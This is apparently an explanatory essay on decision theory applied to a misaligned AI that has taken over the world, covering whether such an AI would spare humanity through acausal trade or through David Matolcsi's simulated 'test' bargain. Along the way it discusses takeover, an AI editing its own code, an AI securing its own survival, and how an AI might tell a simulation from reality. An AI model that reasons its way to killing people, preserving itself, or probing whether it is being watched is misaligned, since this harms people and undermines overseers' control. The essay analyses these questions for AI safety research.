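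Now suppose that human-win worlds exist alongside the AI's own, as branches or as distant planets, and that the AI values what happens there. Its victory tells it which kind of world it is in, but does not make the other kind go away. Let *m* be the share of real worlds, by measure, in which humans won. If the AI spares its humans, it learns two things:

1. AIs that reason as it does also spare their humans in the worlds they control. Those worlds make up 1 − *m* of the total, and each such AI gives up *c*.
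2. Winners who forecast such AIs have probably forecast that they would spare humans. The chance of a reward rises by *a* in the worlds that humans control, which make up *m* of the total, and each reward is worth *r*.

The news is good on balance when *m* × *r* × *a* exceeds (1 − *m*) × *c*. This is the payment condition, except that *m* is the measure of human-win worlds instead of their prior probability. An AI that has updated on its own victory can therefore have the same reason to pay as an AI that never updates.

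| Decision theory | Human-win worlds are only possible | Human-win worlds are real, and the AI values what happens there |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Refuses | Refuses |
| EDT | Refuses | Spares humans if *m* × *r* × *a* > (1 − *m*) × *c* |
| UDT and FDT | Spare humans if *p* × *r* × *a* > (1 − *p*) × *c* | Spare humans on the same condition |

The AI need not be certain that the winners exist. Suppose it gives probability *e* to the view that all the outcomes are real, and otherwise thinks its own world is the only one. If it weighs each branch by its measure, so that all the branches together count as much as a single world would, the same condition applies with *e* × *m* in place of *m*. An EDT agent that thought the many-worlds interpretation only 10% likely, and expected humans to win in half the branches if it is true, would act as though the weight were 5%, which is enough on Greenblatt's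 figures.

So the bargain requires the AI to be updateless only if the rewarding worlds are not real, or if the AI has no other way of taking them into account. Much of the dispute about whether to act on outdated odds does not arise for an EDT agent in a large enough universe. Anthony DiGiovanni, who would not give anything up for the sake of worlds that do not exist, could accept this reasoning and keep that view.

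Even so, *m* can be far smaller than *p*. Suppose the AI's prior resembled the one in Soares's example, with a 20% chance that humans win but nearly every branch having the same outcome. An updateless AI uses the 20% and spares humans. An EDT agent infers from its own victory that humans lost in almost every branch. Worlds where humans won still exist, but they make up so small a share of branches that they can offer the AI almost nothing. If human failures are this correlated across branches, the existence of other branches gives an EDT agent little more reason to spare humans than it would have in a single world, and only an updateless AI has a substantial reason to do so.

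### How strong the evidence is

The philosopher David Lewis objected that EDT recommends an irrational policy of managing the news, and that it "commends the ostrich as rational". His objection seems to apply to the victorious AI, which cannot bring about any reward and would be giving up part of its universe to have grounds for believing that one exists. Isaacs and Levinstein consider the charge questionable. If the AI values paperclips elsewhere, there really are more of them, as far as it can tell, in the worlds where AIs like it spare humans.

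Oesterheld illustrates this kind of reasoning with a game adapted from Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people each choose, without communicating, between adding $2 to every other player's payout and adding $5 to their own. Taking the $5 is better for each player whatever the others do, but each player gets $5 if everyone takes it and $38 if everyone gives. Oesterheld argues that players who know they think alike should give, because each player's choice is evidence about what the others will choose. He extends the argument to agents in distant parts of the universe, who could each promote the others' values while giving up little of what they value themselves. Others call this idea evidential cooperation in large worlds.

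DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, suggests that agents may be much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. If so, a paperclip maximizer's choice might tell it little about what humans would choose. But the AI's bargain does not rest on resemblance alone. The LessWrong post *Evidential cooperation in large worlds potential objections* notes that in classic acausal trade you usually want to check whether the other agent is cooperating, whereas in evidential cooperation you don't.

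The winners do check, and their forecast is about the AI itself, so the AI's decision is evidence about the forecast even if the AI has nothing in common with the forecasters. DiGiovanni's doubt matters more for whether the human winners would keep their side of the bargain at all. The AI cannot infer this from its own readiness to keep a bargain, so it has to estimate it separately when it sets *a*.

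Your choice can also stop being evidence about what the others will do. In another version of Oesterheld's game, a postal worker reads your card, marked "cooperate", before sending it on. He tells you that the postal workers in your area have become almost perfect at predicting the players, and that they expect eighteen of the other nineteen to keep the $5. He then hands back your card in case you want to change it. Your choice now tells you almost nothing new about the others, so an EDT agent keeps the $5. Since the workers tell every player something similar, nearly all of them keep the money and end up poorer than if they had been told nothing.

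The victorious AI could be in the same position. It can learn the winners' rule, which is to reward AIs that would have spared humans, without losing its reason to pay. But if it learned their verdict on it, *a* would fall to zero and it would have no reason to pay, whichever way the verdict had gone. The AI would struggle to calculate the verdict for itself, because a model of the winners' forecast would have to include the AI's own decision. But it could learn something nearly as damaging to the bargain, such as that almost every AI trained the way it was kills its humans. An EDT agent would then have little reason to treat its own choice as evidence about what the others choose.

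Oesterheld's remedy is to commit to cooperating before hearing the prediction, or to adopt a general policy of choosing based on what one knew beforehand. An updateless AI does this by default. It would spare humans regardless of what it had learned about the winners' verdict, as long as the policy looked good under its prior. Updatelessness therefore helps even when human-win worlds are real, if the AI knows too much about what happened in them.

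### How far the AI's values reach

If an EDT agent cares only about the branch it inhabits, *r* is zero, and sparing humans leaves it worse off by *c* no matter how many winners exist. Oesterheld's kind of cooperation also excludes such an AI, because one of the conditions he lists is caring about the rest of the multiverse.

People often have values of this kind. Soares described a friend who gambled for a treat on a quantum coin, lost, and mourned that a different person would get to eat it. On the many-worlds interpretation, a version of the friend was eating the treat in another branch, but that did not console the friend. Before the toss, the friend would presumably have been glad of a treat in either branch. Wei Dai observed that an agent whose values keep shrinking to the worlds it finds itself in would want to bind its later selves, because they would value different things. He found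 this kind of altruism counterintuitive.

Caring only about what is real has a different effect if only one world exists. An updateless paperclip maximizer that cares only about the actual world, whichever one that turns out to be, still counts the reward, because if humans had won, the planets they gave it would have been in the actual world. It spares humans if the payment condition holds. An EDT agent with the same values refuses because it knows that humans didn't win in the actual world.

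How much the AI loses by sparing humans also depends on its values. Matolcsi noted that it might not care much about the last star system at the edge of its reach, which would make *c* smaller than the share of matter it loses. Greenblatt pointed out that it might care less about paperclips made later, which would make any delay a greater loss. So *c* and *r* have to measure what the AI values rather than how much matter is transferred.

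That matters most for an AI with a goal it can fully achieve, such as protecting its reward signal, surviving, or finishing some large but limited task. The last planet adds almost nothing to its chance of success, so it loses little by leaving the Earth alone. Matolcsi thought that humans could ask such an AI for much more, and proposed these terms:

- If the AI creates a successor aligned with humans and hands over power, keeping some protection for itself, it is certain to survive or to achieve its goal.
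- If it keeps power but spares humans, its chance is 50%.
- If it harms humans unnecessarily, its chance is at most 25%.

In Matolcsi's version, these terms apply to an AI that may be in one of the winners' simulations. They would also work as a trade between worlds if the AI cared as much about its goal in human-win worlds as in its own world. Handing over power would then raise its chance of success in human-win worlds from 50% to 100%. At even odds and with *a* equal to 1, it should accept any handover that lowered its chance of success in its own world by less than 50 percentage points.

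Greenblatt thought this proposal would fail because other civilizations would also bid for the universe of an AI willing to trade it for so little, and buyers would have to offer more and more until nobody got a bargain. He expected humans to be able to trade with whoever ended up owning the AI's resources. Matolcsi agreed that this part of his plan was likely to fail, but gave some chance that humans would be the first buyers such an AI thought of.

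If the AI wants to achieve its goal only in its own world, and has already made sure of it, the extra planets the winners could offer elsewhere are worth nothing to it, so *r* is zero. It also has almost nothing to lose by sparing humans, except perhaps some safety. One commenter noted that each year it doesn't use the Earth as a launching pad is another year in which someone might build a rival AI or an asteroid might strike. Even a tiny risk of that kind would lead an AI that wants only to be secure to decide against the humans, unless it had some slight concern for them of its own.

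## Whether an agent should act on odds it knows are out of date

If worlds where humans win never came about, or are extremely rare, only an updateless AI would spare anyone, and it would be acting on odds it knows are out of date. Academic philosophers and the writers who developed UDT and FDT mostly disagree about whether a rational agent should ever do that.

Wei Dai proposed the idea in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which he posted on LessWrong in August 2009, five months after Nesov's post on counterfactual mugging. He asked readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, which can read its own source code and a string of data containing all its memories and everything it has sensed, and must choose an output. The news that the AI has won would be part of that data. The algorithm chooses which output to give for each possible input. LessWrong's article *Updateless Decision Theory*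 describes this as choosing the best "mapping from observations to actions", judged by the algorithm's prior.

### Doing better on average

The main argument for choosing this way is that it earns an average of $4,950 a round in Nesov's game. CDT and EDT agents accept this figure. If asked before the toss, they would agree to pay, but after tails they refuse. LessWrong's article calls this dynamic inconsistency, meaning that the agent makes a plan it can predict it won't carry out.

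Critics answer that the argument is circular. The $4,950 is an average over heads and tails, so it assumes that heads still counts, which is what someone facing Omega after tails is questioning. Defenders reply that people work out decision theory in advance, when both results are still possible, to guide choices they have yet to face. That is a good reason for a reader who has never met Omega to adopt the rule now. It is a weaker reason for someone who first thinks about the matter when they meet Omega, and a victorious AI could be in that position.

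The LessWrong post *Another attempt to explain UDT* describes the updateless agent as all its copies at once. By assumption, its choice affects both the heads world and the tails world, and learning that it is in the tails world changes nothing, "because the theory is 'updateless'". This describes what the agent does, but it doesn't give someone who updates a reason to stop updating.

In a variant of Nesov's game, Omega tosses a coin and asks you for $100 whichever way it lands. It then pays you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid had the coin landed the other way. People who would pay on both sides end up $9,900 ahead whether the coin lands heads or tails, and people who would refuse on both sides get nothing. So people who refuse because the coin has already landed, and keeping $100 beats losing it, end up poorer in the world they actually live in. (An EDT agent might avoid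 this if she took her willingness to pay on heads as a sign that she would have paid on tails.) The AI's bargain lacks this symmetry, because in a world where humans win, nobody asks the AI for anything. The variant shows that ignoring how the coin might have landed can lose you money, but an AI that refuses to spare humans loses nothing it could have had in its own world.

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2017 paper presenting FDT centers on the claim that agents who follow it do better. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed a version of the paper for a journal, pointed out in his published objections, *On Functional Decision Theory*, that "doing better" depends on whom you compare. Suppose you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once, and the blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who pays. Among people who are already facing blackmail, those who pay do far better than those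 who refuse. Refusers do better only if you also count how seldom anyone blackmails them. Similarly, among AIs that have already won, those that kill everyone do better than those that spare humans, unless you add up the results over worlds that include human victories.

Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay the dollar, since you can no longer avoid the blackmail. He concedes that Yudkowsky and Soares find paying irrational, and that neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

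### Agents who cannot bind themselves

The strongest evidence that updating can go wrong comes from cases where an agent loses out in the real world. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) retells one by the philosopher Frank Arntzenius. The Yankees play the Red Sox in ten baseball games, with a 90% chance of winning each. A bet on the Yankees gains $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox gains $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells you whether you will win it.

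Betting on the Red Sox pays $2 instead of $1 if the predictor says you will win, and loses $1 instead of $2 if it says you will lose. An EDT agent therefore bets on the Red Sox every time and expects to end up down $7, while someone who ignored the predictor and always bet on the Yankees would expect to end up $7 ahead. The predictor's information is true and free, but an EDT agent would be better off without it. A CDT agent does well here because the predictor tells her nothing about what will cause either team to win.

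CDT can also lead agents to disaster. In a 2004 paper, Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne imagined Satan cutting an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offering them to Eve at ever shorter intervals over two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, so the whole apple is worth one unit. If she takes infinitely many pieces, God expels her from Eden, a loss of ten units. Taking any given piece leaves her slightly better off, whatever she does about the others. So she takes them all and ends up nine units worse off than if she had refused every piece. If she had been able to bind herself at the start to stop after a hundred pieces, she would have eaten nearly all the apple and stayed in Eden.

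Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne wrote that some situations exploit rational agents who can't bind themselves, and they did not blame decision theory for this. Meacham calls the underlying idea the Binding Principle, which holds that a bad result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. He rejects it. Eve wants to know what to do when she can't bind herself, and the principle implies only that she would be fine if she could. The principle would be a fair defense if no rule could save an agent who can't bind herself, but some rules can.

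Under a rule that Meacham calls cohesive decision theory, the agent considers complete strategies, each of which assigns an act to every decision she might face. She ranks them using her initial credences, the probabilities she started with, and then does what the best strategy prescribes for the decision in front of her. In effect, she does what she would have bound herself to do if she had been able to. This rule is very close to UDT. It requires no willpower and no earlier promise, which helps an AI that never had the chance to make one.

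Several people had asked Meacham why anyone should do what seems reasonable by her initial credences instead of her current ones. He replied that this objection is hard to state without assuming the answer. If "reasonable" means maximizing expected value by one's current credences, the objection assumes the theory he disputes. If it means following cohesive decision theory, the agent is already being reasonable. In his view, a rule is justified by how well its prescriptions match our intuitions about what people should do.

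By that test, the case for the rule is much stronger for Eve than for the AI. Eve ends up worse off than if she had turned down the whole apple, and she can see it coming. An AI that kills everyone ends up with its entire universe. Someone could accept that Eve should stick to a strategy that keeps her in Eden but deny that the AI must stick to one that spares humans. They might hold, for instance, that an agent should follow an old strategy only where abandoning it leads to certain loss. Cohesive decision theory has the advantage of covering both cases with one simple rule, but that won't persuade anyone who thinks it gets the AI's case wrong.

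Meacham also asks whether a decision theory would recommend itself if an agent used it to compare complete strategies, assuming she expects to keep her values, learn in the normal way and follow the theory faithfully. CDT and EDT both fail this test in some cases. In Eden, a CDT agent judges that she would do far better by taking a hundred pieces and stopping than by following CDT piece by piece, which she knows would lead her to take them all.

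### A later self who knows more

The same kind of conflict prompted Dai to ask DiGiovanni, in the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, why anyone would want to bind a later self who knows more. People normally leave decisions to whoever is better informed, and Dai took the wish to do otherwise as a sign that something might be wrong with the decision theory.

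DiGiovanni answered with the example of the hitchhiker, whose later self knows more but also has less to gain. This explains why the two selves disagree, but it doesn't settle which one the agent should follow.

DiGiovanni sides with the later self. He says people usually justify acting as if they cared about nonexistent worlds by appealing to a diachronic norm of rationality, a rule that choices made at different times must fit together. He sees no independent reason to accept such a norm. Without it, someone who cares about the real world has no reason to give anything up for a world that turned out not to be real.

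Most people would say that the neighbour whose house did not burn down should pay in December, but probably because she signed in January and the others relied on her. If, like the AI, she had never signed anything, and the neighbours could only say that she would have signed if they had asked, few people would think she owed several thousand pounds.

Dai does not think an earlier commitment could bind an agent later. He compared such commitments to a child resolving to spend all his money on comic books and action figures if he ever gets rich, which the adult would ignore. Another commenter asked how Dai could say this and endorse UDT, which also has people act against what looks best to them at the time. Dai answered that he no longer fully endorses UDT. He still considers it better than any other specific approach he knows of, but it has a number of open problems, and he is not confident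 that it won't be replaced. He wrote that if he follows something like UDT in the future, it will be because he thinks it is right at that time.

He added that the first problem on his list probably covered the commenter's objection. It concerns indexical values, which refer to the agent's own position. DiGiovanni took the relevant position to be whether a world is real or counterfactual. Dai agreed that an altruist who cared only about worlds that were real in this sense could reject UDT, though he saw no compelling reason to be altruistic in that way. DiGiovanni said that in his experience people have different bedrock intuitions about this.

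The AI's goal could concern either whichever world turns out to be real or this particular world, and arguments about rationality can't determine which. If it concerns whichever world turns out to be real, the AI still has to choose between judging policies by all the worlds that were possible before the outcome and judging acts by the one that is real now. If it concerns this particular world, an updateless AI would ignore the reward from the start.

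### Paying without any commitment

Soares defends paying in *Notes on Can you control the past*, which he wrote to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. His defence does not mention earlier selves or promises. It answers an objection from another philosopher, William MacAskill, that agents like Soares pass up guaranteed payoffs. MacAskill thinks that if you know how the world is and one act leaves you worse off than another, you shouldn't choose it.

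Soares denies that he does. If the driver reads faces accurately, no one who reaches town refuses to pay, so the hitchhiker is wrong to count keeping the money as a possibility. Soares compares the hitchhiker's choice to being told that you may have a cookie or a bonk on the head, and that you are going to choose the bonk. Taking the cookie contradicts what you were told, so you first need to know what happens to people who do that. If they die in the desert, you should take the bonk.

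Soares thinks it makes no difference that real drivers make mistakes. He splits the problem into the case where the driver predicted correctly and the case where the driver didn't. CDT, EDT and FDT agree about how to combine the cases, and everyone agrees that you should keep the money if the driver got you wrong, so any disagreement must be about what to do when the prediction is perfect. Soares calls this a theorem, and says he has written what looks to him like a proof but hasn't had a machine check it.

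Carlsmith suggested that the objector would next call this view plainly false about what would happen, since the hitchhiker is in town and will still be there if he walks away. Carlsmith thought that denying this might be worse than having odd views about what is rational. Soares accepted this as a valid objection to his position, but not the charge about guaranteed payoffs.

Even if Soares is right about the hitchhiker, the argument from contradiction does not apply to the victorious AI, which can win and kill everyone without making any forecast false. An accurate forecast rules out only an AI that would kill everyone if it won and that also collects a reward in the worlds where it loses.

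In the AI's case, Soares has to rely on his claim that nothing marks which of the alternatives an agent imagines is real, so the AI should still give the world where humans won its old weight. DiGiovanni could answer that all the AI's evidence that it has won does mark which one is real. Soares's claim is more persuasive if both worlds exist, but then an EDT agent might also spare humans, provided worlds where humans won were common enough.

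### The bomb

MacAskill's best-known case against FDT comes from his 2019 LessWrong essay, *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. You are the last person in the universe, and you have to take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated you to find out which box you would take, and put a bomb in the left one only if she predicted that you would take the right. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. She left a note explaining that she predicted you would take the right box, so the bomb is in the left.

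FDT recommends taking the left box. A policy of going right costs $100 almost every time, while a policy of going left loses nothing except in the one case in 10²⁴ when the predictor is wrong. Judged in advance, going left is better unless burning to death is worse than losing about 10²⁶ dollars. MacAskill and the forum essayist find this absurd because you can see the bomb.

Some defenders of FDT reply that you might be the simulation, and if you are, your choice determines whether there will be a bomb. The essayist answers that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, and that even a conscious simulation, if selfish, wouldn't care what happened to the original. An AI with good evidence that it has really won could hardly use the defenders' reply either.

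Another reply uses Soares's method of splitting the problem into cases. If the predictor was right about you and you go left, there is no bomb, and this case has nearly all the probability, but only if you keep the odds you had before you read the note. Someone who has read the note and is certain to go left knows that the predictor made a mistake. The method therefore supports going left only for an agent who is already willing to use outdated odds.

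Going left seems mad mostly for reasons that don't apply to the AI. The person in MacAskill's case would give up her life, while the AI would give up a tiny share of its universe. Anyone who really read such a note would also have to believe that something almost impossible had happened, or would happen if she went left, whereas the AI's victory need not have been unlikely. In both cases, though, the agent gives something up in the world it knows it is in and gets nothing there in return.

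In another of the essayist's examples, a predictor puts everyone in the world to sleep and wakes only those he expects to cut off a leg, for no benefit, thirty years later. His predictions are 99.9% accurate. The essayist thinks you would be crazy to cut off your leg once you were awake. This is the hitchhiker's problem with a leg in place of $1,000, but I suspect many people who would pay the driver would keep the leg. Intuitions like these seem to depend on how much must be given up, while the argument for paying the driver does not. That is awkward for Meacham's way of choosing between theories.

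### How the winners make their forecast

FDT has its own difficulty, which affects whether an AI that follows it would keep the bargain. An FDT agent asks what would happen if its decision procedure gave a different output. Because a procedure's output is a mathematical fact, the agent has to suppose something impossible, much like supposing that 7 is even. Schwarz objects that nobody has a good account of how to reason from such a supposition, and that in mathematics anything follows from a false assumption. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves identified this as the main open question for their theory.

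MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about which algorithm something is running. In a passage that the forum essay quotes, he imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. If the minus sign means "positive" in that country, the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. If it means "negative", as it does here, they run different algorithms, and we can't tell which is the case from the inside of the machines alone.

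If the human winners predict the AI's behavior by running a detailed model of it, an AI that follows FDT can treat its decision as determining the prediction, which gives it a reason to spare humans. If they instead rely on how the AI was trained, having noticed that AIs trained that way nearly always kill everyone, FDT treats the link as a mere correlation, and the AI has no reason to spare anyone. The essayist finds it implausible that the AI's choice should depend on the prediction method, especially if both methods would always give the same answer.

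The requirement is less demanding than it sounds. Soares's notes describe Omega's imaginary little sister, Omicron, who can't predict what you would draw on a sheet of paper but can easily tell whether you would take one box or two. She only has to reason correctly about the small part of you that makes such decisions. The winners' superintelligence could likewise predict the AI's choice without modelling the whole AI, though it is unclear where reasoning about a decision procedure ends and spotting a pattern begins.

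In its evidential form, Meacham's rule makes an agent updateless using only ordinary conditional probabilities. She picks the strategy with the best expected outcome, by her initial credences, given that she follows it. Schwarz similarly wondered why agents who follow functional decision theory (FDT) do not just suppose that they are the kind of agent who chooses a certain act, which involves nothing impossible. The drawback is that mere correlations again count as reasons to act. If a lesion made people both ill and fond of smoking, and smoking itself were harmless, an agent of this kind might give up smoking without any benefit. This matters less in the AI's bargain, since the winners could use any reliable forecast to decide whom to reward.

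### What a rational agent ought to do and what this AI will do

Even a conclusive argument for updatelessness would not show that the victorious AI would spare anyone. The forum essayist says that decision theory is about which choices are rational, and that which dispositions are useful and how to program an AI are separate questions. Schwarz allows that an engineer might want to build an agent that refuses blackmail, but thinks the best design depends on the agent's surroundings. If someone set out to punish FDT agents, for example, it would be unwise to build one. For a world like ours, Schwarz would build a CDT agent that cares what happens to others. Such an AI would spare humans without any bargain, but it would not be the misaligned AI this report is about.

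Dai mentioned that people might build UDT into AIs, which would then keep using it until they decided to stop, and they would never stop if UDT always approves of itself. He disapproves of that even more strongly than of adopting UDT himself. The plan would also require people to give an AI a particular way of reasoning that survived its takeover. Soares made a related objection to schemes that need the AI to be irrational in some convenient way. He argued that people are about as able to make an AI irrational in that way as to align it in the first place.

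Matolcsi acknowledged that his plan could fail if the AI laughs at the idea of giving up a tangible planet for beings it has never seen. He guessed that an AI with this attitude would not manage the complicated plot needed to take over the world. But he also noted that some people who are very shrewd in politics would never take such an argument seriously, and that an AI might not spare humans even if doing so were in its interest.

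The AI also would not need a theory in order to pay. Soares observes that people make the right choice at the cash machine out of a sense of honour, because they want to keep their word. An AI might have picked up a similar habit in training, or the opposite one. If it has no settled habit and thinks the question through only after taking over, it will already know that it has won.

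## Binding itself before it knows whether it has won

If an AI commits to the bargain before it knows whether it has won, it never has to decide whether to keep its side when it can no longer gain anything by doing so. The neighbours who insured each other's houses would have the same protection if, in January, they could have changed themselves into people who would pay in December. David Matolcsi's 2024 proposal relies on a similar change, but his AI is uncertain about something else. It has already taken over and knows it has won, but it doesn't know whether the world it has taken over is real.

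### What the AI has to do to pass

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi imagines that humans have aligned a superintelligence and spread across much of the universe. They use a small part of their resources to run the same test a great many times.

1. They simulate a society on the verge of building powerful AI. The simulation only has to fool an AI that is just clever enough to take over a planet. If no computer simulation is good enough, they can set aside real planets, let life evolve there under a sky of fake stars, and watch it with tiny robots.
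2. A misaligned AI takes over the simulated society.
3. To pass, the AI makes sure that nobody builds another dangerous AI, and otherwise harms no one.
4. It then rewrites its own code so that it will never harm the humans and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It may interfere only as much as it must to stop them wiping themselves out.
5. It does this before it makes itself much cleverer or better informed, and therefore before it can expect to tell a simulation from reality.
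6. The winners' superintelligence checks that the change will hold for the AI and its successors. If it will, the winners reveal themselves and give the AI ten planets in the real universe, to use as it likes as long as it tortures no one.
7. An AI that harms the humans, or that starts testing whether its world is real, fails. The winners stop it, and the best it can hope for is a server to run on.

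No one runs the test in a world where humans lost. A real AI that has taken over can only infer that it might be in a test from its own reasoning and from what people wrote before the takeover. Matolcsi said he wrote the post mainly to give a future AI this evidence.

He also specified some terms. An AI that killed people's bodies but kept them running as conscious uploads would get two planets. One that improved the Earth in ways the winners approved of and its inhabitants didn't really mind would get ten on top of the basic ten. He added a rule to keep the planets from becoming a reason to seize power. If a capable AI decided not to scheme and let its makers train its values away, the winners would save a copy from before the training, revive it outside the simulation, and give it at least as much as an AI that took over and then handed power back.

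### Why a causal decision theorist might accept

A CDT agent turns down the ordinary bargain because nothing it does can affect a forecast in another world. In the test, its conduct does affect its reward, because the winners are watching and base the reward on what they see. The agent only has to estimate how likely it is that somebody is watching, and it can do that without a view on acausal trade.

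| What the AI does | If its world is a simulation | If its world is real |
|---|---|---|
| Binds itself to spare humans | Gains ten planets | Loses one planet |
| Kills them | Gets a server at best | Loses nothing |

If *s* is the chance that the AI is in a simulation, binding itself gains the AI an average of 10 × *s* − (1 − *s*) planets, which is positive when *s* is above 1 in 11.

Matolcsi gave a simple way to estimate that chance. Suppose that civilizations like ours align their AI half the time, and that each one that succeeds runs two tests. For every two civilizations, there is one real takeover and two simulated ones, so a young AI that has just taken over should assign a two-thirds chance to being in a simulation. At those odds, binding itself gains it a little over six planets on average.

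If humans succeed less often than that, the winners can run more simulations. Matolcsi also suggested ways to deal with an AI that rates humans' chances as negligible. The winners could simulate people who are worse organised than they were, so that an AI facing them would suspect that more competent humans existed outside. They could simulate a universe much smaller than their own, so that a tiny fraction of the universe outside would still be worth having. They could also tamper with the AI's thinking to make it underestimate the humans, so that no young AI could trust a low estimate of their chances. He was unsure whether such tampering would be ethical.

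Greenblatt warned that other simulators could also sway such an AI, and one commenter doubted that an AI so easily swayed would manage to take over the world. Matolcsi replied that humans might well get their concession first, and that bad deals the AI made later might then not matter.

### After the doubt has gone

Once the AI has rewritten itself, it may go on to conquer the rest of the universe. Matolcsi expects it to grow more confident that its world is real as it expands, since simulators probably wouldn't build a world that large. But by then the change is already in its code. The AI made the change using the odds it believed at the time, so the scheme does not depend on whether a rational agent should act on odds it knows are out of date.

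The AI has an advantage over the child in Wei Dai's example, who vows to spend a future fortune on comic books. The child can only hope to remember the vow and still agree with it as an adult, whereas an AI that can edit itself can decide what its later self will want, or at least what that self will be able to do.

Turchin had earlier suggested messages that would make a young AI suspect it was in a simulation built to test whether it was benevolent, with an unknown number of levels. An AI that discovered one simulation could not then assume that the world outside it was real, and would have to behave well indefinitely. In Matolcsi's version, the AI's doubt has to last only until it has made one change to itself.

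### What a causal decision theorist turns itself into

A CDT agent that expects to meet predictors has a reason to stop being a CDT agent. Suppose it will play Newcomb's game on Friday, and the predictor will examine it on Thursday. On Wednesday it realizes that if it rewrites itself to take only the closed box, the predictor will see this on Thursday and put $1 million in the box. CDT recommends the rewrite because it causes the predictor to put the money there.

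If the predictor examined the agent on Tuesday instead, nothing the agent does on Wednesday can change what is in the box, so the rewritten agent will still take both boxes. Stuart Armstrong (2017), in *Acausal trade*, calls this result clunky and odd, since the agent takes one box from predictors who made their forecast after learning of the change and two boxes from all others. Decision theorists sometimes call the rewritten agent "Son of CDT". An agent that already accepted that its choices correlate with earlier predictions would rewrite itself to take one box in every such game.

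In the AI's bargain, the change matters only if it can causally influence the forecast. Suppose the winners live in a branch that split off from the AI's before it rewrote itself, and they predict what the AI would have done by studying AIs like it. No signal from the AI's branch reaches them, so the rewriting can't affect their forecast, even if they make it a million years later. A CDT agent therefore has no reason to include them in its new rule.

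Under CDT, a reward in a branch that splits off after the AI changes itself can count in favor of the change, because the change can cause the reward. An AI might commit itself to the bargain while humans still had a chance of stopping it. If they did stop it, they could find the commitment in its code and reward it. At Matolcsi's rate of ten planets for one, the AI should make the change if it gives humans more than a 1 in 11 chance of beating it and is certain they would then find the commitment and pay. If the AI won instead, it would still be bound by the commitment.

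Such a change is hard to time. While humans still have a good chance of winning, they also control the AI's training and can examine or overwrite any changes it makes to itself. Once the AI has enough freedom to rewrite its own goals undisturbed, it has probably almost won, and the chance that humans will be there to reward it may be far below 1 in 11. If it waits until the last moments before the takeover, humans recover in almost no branches by Soares's estimate.

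### An agent taken by surprise

Under the heading "A mugging both counterfactual and surprising", Armstrong considers an agent that had no time to prepare. It understands how its choices are correlated with predictions, as an FDT agent does, but it still chooses by CDT. Omega appears, explains counterfactual mugging, and says that the coin has landed tails. If the agent had thought about the game beforehand, it would have turned itself into an agent that pays, because that was profitable before the toss. Now that it knows the result, it would gain nothing by paying.

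Armstrong allows that there may be other reasons to pay, such as symmetry or some philosophical view of rationality. But he thinks the agent was lucky to learn the result before it thought of committing itself, and that it has no reason to give up that advantage. In one version, Omega replaces the coin with the product of 17 and 19. The agent could commit itself before working out the answer, but Armstrong thinks it should obviously do the multiplication instead.

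A future AI is unlikely to be surprised in this way. If it learns from human writing, it will probably have read about counterfactual mugging, and perhaps about this bargain, long before it takes over. But it may not be able to act on that knowledge until afterwards. An AI that knows about the bargain but cannot edit itself until it has won will then be in the same position as Armstrong's agent.

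Armstrong also describes an agent that could not have prepared, because it did not yet exist. Omega tells you there was an even chance that someone with very different and, to you, stupid values would have been born in your place, and asks whether you will do anything for those values. You might have agreed to a deal before you existed, but since you were born, keeping it has never been in your interest. Armstrong calls this insurance that arrives too late. A misaligned AI could reason the same way about the aligned AI that its makers might have built instead.

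However, he regards the deal as ordinary acausal trade if the other worlds exist and the agent cares about them. He also thinks an agent may profit from agreeing if it is unsure whether it is a simulation run before the real agent existed. Matolcsi's test puts the AI in that kind of doubt.

### Whether a young AI could tell

Soares at first argued that an AI would have almost no reason to suspect it was in a simulation. He compared the winners' task to describing a gas that was squeezed into the corner of a box and released long ago. Inventing a plausible arrangement of the particles is easy, but finding one that would gather back into the corner if time ran in reverse is very hard. Likewise, he said, the winners could invent plausible histories in which an AI took over, but almost none would match anything that had happened in a real branch. An AI that saw a world with an ordinary physical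 past should therefore be extremely confident that it was real, unless the winners ran an astronomical number of simulations.

Matolcsi replied that the AI finds it as hard as the winners do to work out which histories are real. It knows that gravity on its planet is 9.8 m/s² and that its creator is called Sam Altman, but it can't tell whether such details are more likely in reality or in a simulation. They are equally surprising either way, so they shouldn't change the odds that it is in a simulation.

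He offered a $100 bet, to be decided by judges, and Soares conceded while they were settling the terms. One of Soares's reasons was that the winners would not have to invent a history. They could wait until a real species in their own territory was about to launch a misaligned AI, and use that as the test. Soares still expected that fooling a superintelligence would be hard in practice, even for another superintelligence, without interfering heavily with its internal checks.

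He also thought that hiding was unnecessary. The winners could arrive openly, buy the AI's makers from it for one star, and give the makers a second star, provided that AIs could foresee such buyers and kept copies of their makers to sell. Matolcsi still wanted to run some hidden simulations. If an AI had explored the universe and found no friendly aliens within reach, it would no longer expect a buyer, but it might still wonder whether it was being watched in a simulation.

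An AI could also use the winners' ethics to work out whether it was in a simulation. If the winners refused to simulate conscious AIs, a conscious AI would know that its world was real. Matolcsi therefore accepts that the AI in a simulation may be conscious, and wants the winners to make sure it ends up glad to have existed. But he would not simulate an AI that was constantly miserable. If people built one by accident, it could conclude that no decent simulator had made it, and decide that it was free to kill everyone. He thinks such an AI is unlikely. Another AI might try to create a miserable being to see whether anyone intervened. His rules count that as testing the simulation, so the winners would stop it.

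### Whether the number of simulations matters

The more simulations the surviving humans run, the surer a young AI should be that it is in one. But Soares's point that the number of simulations makes no difference still holds for an AI that cares about the whole of reality. In his example, humans survive in one branch in a billion, and the survivors in each such branch simulate the AI a trillion times. That makes a thousand simulated takeovers for every real one, so a young AI should be about 99.9% sure that it is in a simulation, but the survivors still own only a billionth of everything.

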